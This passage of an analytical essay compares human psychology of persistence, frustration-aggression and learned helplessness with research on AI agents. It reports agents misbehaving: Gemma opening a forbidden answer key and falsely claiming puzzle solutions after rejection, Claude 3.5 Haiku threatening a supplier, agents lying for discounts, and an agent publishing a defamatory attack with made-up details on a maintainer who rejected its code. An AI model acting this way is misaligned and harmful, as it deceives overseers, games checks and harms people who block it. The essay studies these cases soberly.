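| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 points |

Xiao and Yu counted an effect as detected only if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero and a paired test remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. By this standard, they detected the dead-end effect in every model except MiniMax. The interval was 10.3 to 20.6 points for Opus 5 and 55.3 to 70.1 for Qwen3-Next. Luna's effect, though detected, came to only seven runs out of 197. They detected an effect of context load only in Qwen3-Next, since every other model switched in all of its runs after the neutral history.

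The vending-machine runs left open whether the content of an agent's context matters as well as its length. Xiao and Yu helped answer this by keeping the length almost constant and changing what the text was about. The change made a difference for eight of the nine models, and a very large difference for one of those eight.

### Is a dead-end history a sunk cost?

Xiao and Yu present this as their sunk-cost test, but the agents hadn't spent anything. The ten steps in the history didn't use up any of the 12 calls in the budget, and the agents hadn't made the searches. They only had a text saying that they had, whereas a person in the same position would remember doing the work.

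After reading ten searches about the organizing committee and its members, an agent might also reasonably infer that the committee was relevant to the question, and nothing indicated that those searches led nowhere. The neutral history had the same length and form but suggested no such lead, so some of the 63.5 points may reflect a misleading clue. The instruction to continue from where it had left off could also have encouraged the agent to continue along the wrong chain.

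Another of Xiao and Yu's experiments, in which a user proposed a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it, suggests that dead-end histories do more than plant a wrong idea. Accuracy fell by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no detected loss for Opus 5 or the two Sonnet models. With dead-end histories, by contrast, Opus 5 lost three times as many points as Sol. MiniMax lost 21.5 points of accuracy to the wrong suggestion but was unaffected by dead ends. The two experiments used different documents and measured different things, so the comparison is rough. Still, if dead-end histories worked only by planting a wrong idea, the models most easily misled by a suggestion should also have been the worst at leaving a dead end.

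The size of the investment seems to matter less than a sunk-cost account would predict. Qwen3-Next already switched much less often after two dead-end steps, and the other models' switching declined slightly or not at all as the number of steps rose to ten.

Xiao and Yu also ran a version in which the agents did the work themselves. The search tool favoured the wrong chain for the first five searches, then returned to normal. Those five searches came out of the agent's own budget. Most models often stopped before reaching a normal search. Opus 5 almost always reached one and then switched in 85.4% of cases. Qwen3-Next reached one in only 25 of 200 runs but switched in 24 of those. It may already have been searching more widely in those 25 runs, so the result doesn't show that it is good at leaving dead ends. This version also had no neutral comparison, so it can't show how much the agents'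 own wasted effort held them back.

### Does it matter whose work it was?

To test agents for self-justification, Xiao and Yu rewrote the dead-end steps as notes, one line per step. In one version, they told the agent that the notes were its own work so far, and in the other, that a previous assistant had left them.

None of the ten models showed a significant difference. The tenth was Claude Fable 5, which was missing from the earlier test because its safety filter blocks fabricated records of tool use. For eight models, the data were precise enough to rule out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. Qwen3-Next showed the largest difference, switching 8 points less often after another assistant's work, the opposite of what self-justification predicts. That difference was not quite significant even before the correction for multiple comparisons (p = .056).

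This result and o4-mini's allocations in the copy of Staw's experiment are fairly good evidence that these models don't persist out of self-justification. But the test had less power than the number of models suggests. For Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Sol, the confidence interval runs from −1.9 to +1.9 points, the same as when they switched in every run both with and without a neutral history. They probably switched every time here too, whoever had supposedly written the notes, in which case the test could not detect an effect of ownership in these three models. If Opus 5 did always switch, the same ten steps kept it on the wrong path in 15% of runs when they looked like a transcript of its own searches, and in none when they looked like a summary.

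The result also doesn't rule out human-like sunk-cost effects in agents. Olivola found that people respond to costs that someone else has sunk, so a person who hates waste might persist with a colleague's failing project as well as her own. An agent that treated all wasted work alike would do the same, and Xiao and Yu's comparison would find no difference. The comparison can count against self-justification, but it doesn't test whether agents persist because they dislike waste or want to finish what someone has started.

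### Abandoning a half-full net

Unlike these experiments, a fishing game that Holton and colleagues published in 2024 measures how much persistence would be reasonable. The player picks crabs, octopuses or fish and tries to fill a net with that one kind of animal. Each turn, the game offers a certain number of each. Taking the same kind again adds to the net, but taking another kind empties it first. A full net earns a point. The offers drift and sometimes jump, so giving up a partly filled net is often worthwhile.

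In an appendix to *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared people with five language models on this game, running each model 40 times. They calculated how much a player would gain by abandoning the net at each point, then found the gain at which a player was equally likely to stay or leave. This indifference point is zero for a perfect player, and a higher number means staying too long. The calculation already accounts for losing what is in the net, so a sensible reluctance to throw away progress can't explain a positive score.

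People scored 3.17 on average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.49 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B scored 2.67, and neither differed significantly from people. OpenAI's GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, scored 4.55, which means it stayed longer than people did. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, scored −1.68, which means it gave up too soon. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned a net in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each of those 10, so Molinaro and colleagues couldn't calculate a score for it.

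Claude's behaviour in the fishing game probably has little to do with what was in the net, although on its own it looks like an extreme case of the sunk cost fallacy. Claude also kept repeating itself in the paper's main experiment, where it had no progress to lose. Players in that experiment chose which of six potions to brew and tried to discover its recipe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same potion as on the previous turn 93% of the time, although only 7% of its attempts worked. People repeated their choice 54% of the time. GPT-5 also repeated its choice 93% of the time, but 87% of its attempts worked, so repetition was a way to keep succeeding.

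A model that scores like people doesn't necessarily persist for the same reason. Qwen3 32B stayed with its nets about as long as people did but filled only 34.1 of them, compared with 38.6 for people, partly because it chose worse alternatives when it switched. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched people on every measure, but the human data were public, and Molinaro and colleagues can't rule out that Google trained the model on those data.

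### Why stories and working agents give different answers

The studies disagree partly because they tested different models. Xiao and Yu tested ten models, which did not include o4-mini or gpt-oss-120B, and the effect of dead ends on those ten ranged from none to very large. Someone who had tested only MiniMax would have concluded that dead ends do not affect agents. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the format, researchers would need to test the same model with both a vignette and a dead-end history.

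The format probably matters as well, because the tasks require different things. In Bose's stories, the model reads that a project has poor prospects and chooses whether to continue. In Staw's experiment, it is given the results of both divisions. In both cases it already has the relevant facts and only has to act on them. An agent with a dead-end history has to notice that its searches are getting nowhere, decide that the approach is at fault and think of another search. It can fail at any of these steps without giving any weight to past effort.

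A story about a bad investment resembles the examples economics textbooks use to teach people to ignore sunk costs, so a model that has learned the lesson can apply it. Ten searches about the organizing committee of the Norwick Trials don't resemble those examples, so a model could give correct advice about sunk costs and still spend a long time on the wrong documents, as a person could.

The two formats also differ in that a vignette describes an earlier investment in a sentence or two, while the dead-end history is a run of near-identical actions. An agent might keep searching the wrong chain because it is copying those actions, without considering the effort already invested.

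An experiment could separate these explanations by giving every agent the same wrong lead and varying only the work that seemed to have led to it. Some agents would read a one-line note that the organizing committee looked promising, and others would find the same lead after ten repetitive, fruitless searches or ten varied ones. If past effort makes agents persist, they should take longer to abandon the lead after ten searches of either kind than after the note. If they are copying, they should abandon it sooner after the varied searches than after the repetitive ones.

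## Does being blocked from a goal lead to aggression, in people and in agents?

An agent that meets an obstacle can threaten or attack people as well as repeat itself. In a simulation, Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened its supplier, and in early 2026 a coding agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its work. The frustration-aggression hypothesis links obstacles to aggression. Psychologists now defend a much weaker version than the original, and the conditions they have added help in judging what agents do.

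### How psychologists weakened the 1939 claim

*Frustration and Aggression* (1939), by the Yale researchers Dollard, Doob, Miller, Mowrer and Sears, uses "frustration" to mean anything that stops someone from reaching a goal. In everyday speech, the word usually means the feeling that follows. Simply Psychology's student reference page, *Frustration-Aggression Hypothesis*, gives both definitions.

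On the first page of the book, the five psychologists claimed that aggression "always presupposes the existence of frustration" and that frustration "always leads to some form of aggression". The second claim is easy to refute if taken literally, since some people who miss a train just sit down and read. Reviewers took it literally. Ellsworth Faris's *Review of Frustration and Aggression* described the book as a defence of both claims and added that they came from a statement by Freud that he later repudiated.

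Two years later, in *The Frustration-Aggression Hypothesis*, Miller, Sears and colleagues (1941) withdrew the second claim, that frustration always leads to some form of aggression, but kept the first as a working hypothesis. They wrote that the word "always" had wrongly suggested that frustration has no other effects, and had blurred the difference between an urge to attack and an actual attack. In the new version, frustration produces urges towards several kinds of response, including some form of aggression.

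The urges differ in strength, and people act on the strongest first. Suppose a man's key won't turn in his front door. His strongest urge may be to try the key again, then to ring the bell, then to kick the door. If someone answers the bell, he can go in, and the urge to kick the door fades. If nobody does, the urge to ring weakens and the urge to kick takes over. The longer the door stays shut, the more likely he is to kick it. Miller and colleagues did not say that he must eventually kick it, because that depends on how strong each urge is, which nobody could measure. Fear of punishment can also hold him back.

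This version is more believable but harder to test, because a frustrated person may feel an urge to attack without acting on it. Miller and colleagues suggested two ways to detect the urge. An experimenter could remove the fear of punishment and see whether aggression appeared, or add a second frustration too mild to cause aggression by itself. If the mild frustration then led to aggression, the urge must already have been there.

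The reason for the obstacle also matters. In 1952, Nicholas Pastore asked people how they would react to frustrating situations, each written in two versions. In one version, for example, a bus driver deliberately drives past the stop, and in the other the passing bus is out of service and on its way to the garage. The delay is the same, but people reported much more aggressive reactions when the obstruction was arbitrary. They were only describing what they would do, though, and some may have been unwilling to admit to anger at a driver who had done nothing wrong.

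In 1962, Eugene Burnstein and Philip Worchel tested this with real discussion groups. One member kept interrupting, either for no good reason or because he had trouble hearing. In private, everyone rejected the man who had no excuse. Half also rejected the man with the hearing problem when rejection carried no punishment, and 27% did when it carried one. In public, only 29% rejected the first man and nobody rejected the second. A good excuse therefore reduced people's hostility, but some people also hid their hostility in public, as Miller and colleagues would have expected.

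Berkowitz (1989), in *Frustration-aggression hypothesis*, reviewed the evidence and proposed the revision that later researchers have mostly used. He limited the hypothesis to people who had expected to reach a goal and to hostile aggression, which comes from emotion. He also proposed that frustration produces an urge to attack only to the degree that it is unpleasant. If so, arbitrary treatment matters largely because it makes frustration more unpleasant, and an obstacle that is nobody's fault can still produce some aggression. Dill and Anderson (1995), in *Effects of frustration justification on hostile aggression*, tested that last prediction. They found that people who were frustrated for a good reason were more hostile than people who were not frustrated, but less hostile than people who were frustrated without a good reason.

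*Frustration Aggression Theory* (Grimm, 2008), an encyclopedia entry, lists further conditions. According to work by Baron in 1977, an obstacle leads to aggression only if it is unexpected, and how close the person was to the goal seems to matter too. Grimm also reports the criticism that no single case can count against Berkowitz's version of the theory, because when a frustrated person does not attack, a defender can always say that something inhibited the attack.

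Obstacles make people more likely to be aggressive, especially when the obstacles are unexpected or seem unfair, but people often respond in other ways. To test whether the same is true of agents, a researcher would have to compare how often agents attack when they meet an obstacle and when they do not.

### What counts as an attack

The review article *Human Aggression* defines aggression as behavior intended to harm another person. The attacker must also believe that the act will harm the target and that the target wants to avoid it. This definition excludes accidental harm. It also excludes the pain a dentist causes, because the dentist believes the patient has accepted it.

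Psychologists also distinguish hostile aggression, which expresses anger, from instrumental aggression, which uses harm to get something else. A mugger who wants a wallet, for example, may not be angry with its owner. But Smith and Mackie write in *Interpersonal Aggression* that most aggression mixes several motives, including anger and some thought of what the aggressor might gain or lose.

Much of what observers call misbehaviour in agents is neither hostile nor instrumental aggression. An agent that opens a file it was told to leave alone has broken a rule, but it hasn't tried to hurt anybody. An agent that lies to get a discount costs the supplier money, but only as a by-product. Haiku's threats come closer to hostile aggression, but they came with demands for payment, so they could be instrumental.

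The most careful experiment so far on how repeated rejection affects a language model measured rule-breaking. If researchers counted every broken rule as aggression, they could easily confirm the 1939 hypothesis with evidence of cheating.

### Telling a model that it is wrong

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, a model that Google released for public download in 2025. The paper first tested whether rejection made the model's replies sound frustrated. In one setting, the model worked on impossible puzzles and was told "Still wrong. Think harder." after every answer. In another, it answered ordinary user requests and got the same reply. In a third, a second language model dismissed its work and kept changing the requirements. The fourth setting involved a distressed user and no rejection.

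Each setting had 12 scenarios, each with a matched control that had the same task and number of turns but no frustrating replies. Claude Sonnet 5 scored the frustration in Gemma's final reply from 0 to 10 without knowing which version it was reading.

| Setting | Rejections | Frustration after the challenge | Frustration in the control | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible puzzles | 7 | 5.83 | 3.08 | 2.75 |
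| Ordinary requests | 4 | 4.58 | 0.33 | 4.25 |
| Critic who kept changing demands | 7 | 3.17 | 1.00 | 2.17 |
| User in crisis | 0 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.58 |

All four rises were statistically significant. The rise was largest for ordinary requests, where it appeared in all 12 scenarios and Gemma apologized for its "repeated failures". Frustration grew from turn to turn, then fell to almost nothing when the researchers asked an unrelated question about a refrigerator.

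Comparing these settings cannot show whether unfairness affects how frustrated Gemma sounds, because they also differed in their tasks and in the number of rejections. Rejecting a reasonable answer to an ordinary request is more arbitrary than rejecting a wrong answer to a puzzle, and it produced a larger rise in frustration, as Pastore's finding would predict. But the puzzles produced the highest score after rejection, and their rise was smaller only because impossible puzzles made Gemma sound frustrated even without rejection. The critic who kept changing the demands was at least as arbitrary as those in the other settings, yet produced the smallest rise of the three settings with rejections.

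The scores reflect how the text sounds, and other measures did not always match them. Jhaveri and colleagues also used probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept in a model's internal activity. The reading from their frustration probe barely changed on the puzzles, where the replies sounded most frustrated. Gemma's answers to a standard mood questionnaire stayed strongly negative after the refrigerator question, although its tone had recovered.

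### Seven rejections and a forbidden answer key

In the main experiment, the researchers ran 72 new scenarios three times each. Gemma received up to seven rejections or the same number of neutral replies, then had a chance to misbehave. Depending on the scenario, it could claim to have solved an impossible puzzle, open a forbidden answer key, agree with a false statement, or quit.

Gemma misbehaved in 49% of runs after seven neutral replies and in 65% after seven rejections, a rise of 15.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 20.0). Both conditions had the same number of turns, so conversation length cannot explain the difference. The researchers also changed nothing inside the model, whereas much of the earlier evidence that such states affect behaviour came from experiments that directly altered a model's internal activity.

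Almost all of the rise came from the answer key, which Gemma opened 38 percentage points more often after rejection. In one run it wrote that it had exhausted "all logical approaches" and would now open the key. Since the overall rise was 15.5 points, about two in five of the opportunities must have involved the key. The researchers chose that mix, and with fewer answer keys the same model would have shown a smaller overall rise.

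None of the four opportunities allowed Gemma to harm the person who had rejected its answers, so the experiment could not have detected aggression even if rejection caused it. Under the 1941 revision, opening the answer key is a non-aggressive response to frustration, like ringing the doorbell when the key won't turn.

### Is cheating a sign of frustration?

Rejection in this experiment may put the model into a state that works like frustration, but it also gives the model information. After seven rejections, Gemma has good evidence that its next honest answer will fail too, which it doesn't have after seven neutral replies. Even an entirely calm problem-solver would find the answer key more attractive after the rejections.

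The pattern of misbehaviour fits the calm explanation fairly well. Rejection mainly increased Gemma's use of the one option that supplied a correct answer. If rejection had weakened Gemma's respect for rules in general, other kinds of misbehaviour should also have increased noticeably. Rejection did not make Gemma worse at correcting arithmetic errors, a task where it had nothing to gain from the key.

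The probes provide some evidence on the other side. Jhaveri and colleagues read them from Gemma's reply just before each opportunity to misbehave and found that higher frustration or desperation predicted misbehaviour, even after adjusting for the number of rejections. An increase of one standard deviation in either reading raised the odds of misbehaviour by about 31%, which would raise a 49% chance of misbehaving to about 56%. The score for how frustrated the reply sounded did not predict misbehaviour.

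The researchers had trained these probes on separate stories about setbacks, which contained no misbehaviour. That makes the prediction more impressive but leaves open what the probes detect. They might respond to the model's estimate that its attempts are failing, which a calm problem-solver would also use. The analysis was secondary, and the researchers added some of its statistical controls along the way. It also did not adjust for how far into a neutral conversation each reading came.

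Jhaveri and colleagues tested whether the internal state causes the misbehaviour by steering the model, which means pushing its internal activity in a chosen direction. Pushing it towards desperation lowered misbehaviour slightly, from 45.0% to 41.1%, but a push of the same size in a random direction lowered it by almost exactly as much. The test therefore showed no effect specific to desperation. They call this weak evidence against a causal role, because their pushes were small and a stronger one might have had an effect.

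Their own view of frustration is close to the calm explanation. They draw on a theory by the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier, in which emotions signal how quickly a person is approaching a goal. Frustration signals that an approach isn't working and that it is time to try another. If something in Gemma plays that role, it could lead to a shortcut, among other things, though this would still not be aggression. It would then matter somewhat less whether Gemma cheated from frustration or from calculation.

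A direct test would let the model harm the person who rejected its answers when doing so could not help with the task. For example, after the last rejection, the model might fill in a confidential report on that person's conduct. If rejection made the report more damaging than the facts warranted, and arbitrary rejection did so more than fair rejection, the model would resemble people much more closely. Researchers could separate the effect of the model's state from the effect of the information in the rejections by having one person reject the answers and another write the report's instructions, so that the model had nothing to gain.

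An experiment cited by Jhaveri and colleagues comes close to testing this. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found a direction in the internal activity of many models that responds to harm aimed at the model, including repeated rejection of its work. They then gave models options that would harm a user, some of which offered the model nothing in return. Models almost never chose to harm the user, even when mistreatment in the conversation had raised activity along this direction. When the researchers steered them along it, the models chose harm in 25 to 75% of trials, so steering can produce harm that gains the model nothing.

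These results could differ in other models. Gemma 3 27B had a high baseline, misbehaving about half the time without any rejection. Another team tested seven models and, in two of them, including Gemma, found no robust link between hidden pleasant or unpleasant states and the model's choices, so Gemma may be a poor model for studying that link.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Outside the laboratory, the clearest report of an agent attacking someone who had blocked it dates from February 2026. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* is by Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer who helps decide which code changes to accept into matplotlib, a Python plotting library. An agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change, and he closed the request.

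The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers and give them a personality. Willison (2026) recounts in *12th February 2026* that it had picked a small performance improvement from a list marked as good first tasks. Matplotlib requires a human contributor who can show that they understand the change. Shambaugh explains that the project had also set this task aside to teach new programmers, and that he had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to do it himself. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth including.

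The agent replied with a link to a blog post of roughly 1,100 words that it had written about Shambaugh. It named him in the title and wrote that he had refused the code because he felt threatened by AI and wanted to protect "his little fiefdom". It used his own record of contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy. According to Shambaugh, the post also included made-up details, and the agent had searched the internet for personal information about him. In a second post, the agent listed lessons it had learned, including that contributors should "fight back". It later apologized, then kept proposing changes to other projects.

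This behavior outwardly closely resembles what the human theory describes. The agent was close to its goal when a particular person stopped it, and it attacked that person's character. It also presented the refusal as prejudice, the kind of arbitrary treatment that made Pastore's respondents angriest.

The attack could also have been a tactic. Shambaugh thinks the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code, and the post does argue that projects should judge contributions on merit. As in most human aggression, both explanations may be true, and the published text isn't enough to tell which better explains why the agent wrote it.

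### How far did a person direct it?

If a person told the agent to write the post, the case is weak evidence of how agents respond to obstacles. There was good reason to suspect that someone had. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* warned that people were overhyping such agents, and that humans were behind much of the apparently striking AI behaviour on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The case's entry in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm, has a title worded as an allegation.

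Shambaugh found from the agent's public activity that it had worked continuously for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack 8 hours in. A person could hardly have kept this up by hand. But an operator can send instructions to an agent while it runs, so we can't tell from the log whose idea the post was.

The operator then came forward anonymously. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator describes a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had instructions to find and fix bugs, manage its own schedule and blog often about its work. When it reported comments from other people, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator says they neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication, and that they told the agent to act more professionally only after complaints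 began.

One sentence of the statement literally reads as though the operator did tell the agent what to say, but a "not" seems to be missing, since the rest of the passage denies any such instruction. The Decoder also reported the statement as a denial. It is an unverified claim by an anonymous person with an obvious reason to play down their role.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction. He pointed to how quickly it researched and wrote the post, the style of the text, and the fact that it apologized and attacked nobody else, which a person who wanted trouble would probably not have arranged. He gave a 20% chance that the operator had ordered or approved the attack. Nobody outside has the agent's private logs, and the operator left it running for six days after the post appeared. He gave the remaining 5% to a human pretending to be an agent. These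 are the estimates of one man, who was the target, but he gave evidence both for and against the explanation he thought most likely.

Even if the operator gave no order, the agent's instructions may explain much of what it did. OpenClaw agents read a file that describes their character. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God", with instructions to have strong opinions and not let humans or other AIs "bully or intimidate" it. The instructions also forbade being an "asshole" and leaking private information, but allowed everything else. The agent could edit the file, and the operator could not say when the line about not standing down was added.

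An agent with this character and a blog to write could produce an angry post about a refusal just by following its instructions. To find out whether being blocked contributed to the post, someone would have to run the same agent with an ordinary character file, and run this one in a case where the maintainer delayed or accepted its code. Nobody has reported running these tests.

This is also only one case among many refusals. Matplotlib and other open-source projects were already receiving large numbers of low-quality contributions from coding agents, and Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack like this. OpenClaw was only about two weeks old, so the lack of earlier cases is not strong evidence that such attacks are rare. But if refusals commonly led agents to attack maintainers, other maintainers would probably have been attacked soon after.

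### Hostile words and hostile acts

Observers usually notice an agent's hostility first in its language, so it is useful to know whether hostile language leads to hostile acts. Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, using a simulated town of 25 characters, all run by the model Mistral Small. They randomly divided the characters into two groups and ran the simulation 40 times, each for three simulated days.

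In some runs, the researchers repeatedly inserted statements into each character's context and memory saying that it felt the other group threatened its safety and resources. In other runs, the statements described a threat to its values and traditions, or both kinds of threat, or there was no threat. A larger Mistral model then judged which actions were hostile to the other group, and a classifier checked conversations for hateful language.

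Threats to safety and resources increased hostile acts about twice as much as threats to values did, and they also increased hateful language. Hateful language in one hour did not predict more hostile acts or more hateful language in the next. But favouritism towards a character's own group persisted from hour to hour and predicted later hostile acts. Hostile acts peaked early and then became less common, although the threatening statements continued. Hostile acts were also less common after friendly contact between the groups.

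The study does not test the frustration-aggression hypothesis, because the experimenters told the characters what they felt instead of blocking them from a goal. The experimenters chose Mistral Small because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, both older models, had suppressed the hostility or refused to produce it in preliminary tests, so the results apply to a model selected for being less restrained.

Its finding about language also needs some caution. The classifier for hateful language was only moderately accurate, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and errors of that size can hide a real connection. The study also blurred the line between words and acts, since its example of a hostile act is a character who interrupts a discussion to denounce the other group.

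Still, the result agrees with what Jhaveri and colleagues found in Gemma, where a frustrated tone did not predict rule-breaking. Two quite different experiments suggest that angry language is a poor guide to what a model will do next. The maintainer's case differs because the agent's angry language did harm as soon as the agent published it on its public blog.

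## When does repeated failure end in giving up?

Despairing language may be as poor a guide to an agent's next step as angry language, since Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered in the vending-machine test after writing about existential dread. Experimenters who studied giving up in animals could not ask the animals how they felt, so they counted how often the animals tried. They found that animals became passive after bad experiences they could do nothing about, but not after bad experiences they could control.

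### Dogs that stopped trying

In *Effects of Inescapable Shock upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, Overmier and Seligman (1967) strapped dogs into a cloth hammock and gave them electric shocks they could not stop. One group received 64 shocks of five seconds each. A day later, the experimenters put each dog in a box with a shoulder-high barrier across the middle. The lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. Jumping the barrier ended the shock, or prevented it if the dog jumped before it began. If the dog did not jump within 60 seconds, the trial ended.

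Eight dogs with no earlier shocks failed to escape in 16 of their 80 trials. The eight dogs from the hammock failed in 68 of theirs, and five of them never escaped. At first they yelped and ran about like the others, but they soon fell silent and stayed where they were until the shock stopped. Even a dog that jumped the barrier often sat through the next shock. They were physically able to jump the barrier, since some of them jumped it between trials.

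Overmier and Seligman tested two other explanations for the dogs' failure. One was that the dogs had got used to shocks, but another group given about 40% more current in the box did not do significantly better. The other was that the dogs had learned to tense their muscles in the hammock in a way that later interfered with jumping. To rule this out, the experimenters paralysed eight dogs with curare during the shocks, so that they could not learn any movement. Those dogs later failed in 47 of 80 trials, compared with 13 of 80 for dogs that had been paralysed but not shocked.

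The effect also wore off quickly. Dogs that first entered the box 24 hours after the shocks failed in 57 of 80 trials, but dogs that first entered it after 48 hours failed in only 18, about as many as dogs that had received no shocks.

These comparisons could not show whether the shocks themselves or the lack of control had made the dogs passive. Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, separated the two with a yoked control, a group that receives the same outcomes as another group but cannot influence them. Eight dogs in the hammock could end each of 64 shocks by pressing a panel with their heads. Another eight had panels that did nothing, and each of their shocks lasted as long as the first group's average on that trial. The yoked dogs typically stopped pressing after about 30 shocks. A day later, both groups and eight dogs that had received no shocks had ten trials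 each in the box.

| Treatment in the hammock | Average failures in 10 trials | Dogs that failed 9 or 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| Could end the shocks | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| No shocks | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |
| Same shocks, no control | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |

Dogs that had controlled their shocks escaped as well as dogs that had not been shocked before. Seligman and Maier had excluded two dogs that never learned to use the panel, which might have left quicker learners in the group with control. They tested one of the excluded dogs and it escaped normally, but they waited 48 hours, by which time the dogs in the earlier experiment had recovered too.

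A week later, Seligman and Maier retested the six yoked dogs that had failed nine or ten times. Five still failed on every trial. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, the dogs that recovered after 48 hours had never failed in the box. Seligman and Maier suggested that an emotional state that would otherwise have faded had become attached to the box.

In a second experiment, nine dogs first learned to escape in the box and then received uncontrollable shocks in the hammock. They pressed the useless panels more than dogs without that experience did, and a day later they escaped normally. Nine other dogs had first received inescapable shocks in the box, which did not protect them.

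Seligman and Maier concluded that the yoked dogs had learned that a shock was equally likely to end whether they acted or not, and so stopped acting. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) reversed this passivity by repeatedly forcing passive dogs to make the response that ended the shock.

### Noise, puzzles and people

Hiroto (1974) adapted the dog experiments for people, using loud noise instead of shocks. Those who had been unable to stop the noise tended to sit through later noise that they could have stopped by moving a knob. People also escaped less often if they tended to see events as outside their control, or if Hiroto told them that the task depended on chance.

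In that study the training and the test both used noise, so people might have learned only that trying to stop this noise was hopeless. In *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, Hiroto and Seligman (1975) divided 96 students among four experiments that combined two kinds of training with two kinds of test. In the noise training, some students could stop each of 45 loud tones by pressing a button four times. Others heard tones of the same length and were told they could stop them, but their button did nothing. A third group just listened.

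The training had three puzzles of ten cards each. Each card showed two patterns, and the student had to work out which feature, such as a square border, made a pattern correct. Some students received honest feedback. Others heard "correct" on five of the ten cards in a fixed order, whatever they chose, and were then told that their final answer was wrong. A third group only looked at the cards.

The students then faced either noise that they could stop or 20 anagrams, all scrambled in the same order, so a student who worked out how IARDT became "triad" could solve the rest quickly. Hiroto and Seligman found that earlier failure impaired performance in all four experiments, even when the second task differed from the first. Students who had failed to stop a noise did worse at anagrams, and students who had been given unsolvable puzzles did worse at escaping noise. Each group had only eight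 members, and some measures showed no clear difference. After the uncontrollable noise, for example, students left more anagrams unsolved but were not significantly slower to discover the shared order.

A student's failure to solve an anagram is also weaker evidence of giving up than a dog sitting still on an electrified floor, because the student may have been trying as hard as anyone but thinking less clearly. Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, reviewed the first decade of this research and described effects on thinking and emotion as well as motivation.

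### How people explain a failure

The original theory did not easily explain why the same failure discourages one person and not another. *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* (1976) offered part of the answer, using an experiment with depressed and non-depressed students. Unsolvable problems made the non-depressed students worse at anagrams, much as depression did. But depressed students improved greatly when they blamed their failure on the difficulty of the problems rather than their own incompetence. Failure therefore seemed to do damage only when it lowered people's belief in their own competence.

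In 1978, Lyn Abramson, Seligman and John Teasdale rebuilt the theory around such explanations, which they sorted by whether the cause lies in the person or the situation, whether it is lasting or temporary, and whether it affects many areas of life or only one. A woman who fails a driving test might blame her nerves that morning, a cause in herself that is temporary and limited to the test. If she decides instead that she is no good at learning anything, the cause is also in herself, but it is permanent and affects everything she tries. In the revised theory, seeing the cause as lasting makes the helplessness last, seeing it as general makes it spread to other tasks, and seeing it in oneself lowers self-esteem.

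The theory requires the explanation to come before the giving up. A person might instead stop trying first and settle on a reason afterward, and then the reason wouldn't predict anything. This order is hard to establish in people, but an agent's context often shows when it gave an explanation relative to its actions. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest vending-machine run, the agent explained an empty storeroom as a complete system failure, a very general explanation, and then closed the business. An experimenter could replace that explanation with "the delivery is probably late" and see whether the agent still closed the business.

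### The reversal of 2016

In 2016, Maier and Seligman concluded that prolonged shock makes animals passive by default, and that animals can learn they have control, which suppresses the passivity. This reversed their theory of learned helplessness. For nearly fifty years, psychologists had held that animals learned to be helpless, as the theory's name suggests.

The 1967 results fit both versions, because each predicts that dogs with control will escape and yoked dogs will not. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes the experiment that distinguished them. Amat and colleagues let rats end shocks by turning a wheel while silencing the ventral medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. If helplessness is learned, silencing the region should not affect these rats later, because they have learned nothing harmful.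 If passivity is the default and control suppresses it through that region, the rats should be passive later despite having had control. The rats learned to use the wheel as usual, but in a new escape task a day later they were as passive as rats that had never had control.

*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes the neural mechanism behind helplessness. Prolonged aversive stimulation strongly activates serotonin-producing neurons in the brainstem, which produces passivity and fear. A response that gives the animal control over the stimulation activates circuits in the prefrontal cortex, which detect the control and inhibit those neurons.

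The older theory tries to explain how an animal learned to give up, while the newer one tries to explain what had kept it trying. But the newer theory concerns prolonged exposure to something painful or frightening, and its decisive evidence comes from rats. Three unsolvable card puzzles probably don't cause that kind of stress, so the behavior of the students in Hiroto and Seligman's study may still be better explained by an expectation that nothing they did would matter.

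### Why effort can rise before it falls

All these experimenters tested their subjects after a long run of uncontrollable events: 64 shocks, 45 tones or 30 cards. Several psychologists argued in 1975 that a short run could have the opposite effect.

Camille Wortman and Jack Brehm combined helplessness with Brehm's theory of reactance, in which people who lose a freedom they expected to have become more motivated to get it back. They predicted that someone who expects to control an outcome and then fails will at first try harder, and may become angry. She will try less only once repeated failure has convinced her that she has no control. Both reactions should be stronger the more the outcome matters to her. Someone who never expected to have control should give up without first trying harder or becoming angry.

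Eric Klinger proposed a longer sequence for people committed to a goal they cannot reach. They pursue it more vigorously, then become aggressive, then feel low and withdraw, and finally recover and turn to other things. In this account, giving up is an ordinary step in letting go of a goal, and the aggression described by frustration theorists comes just before it.

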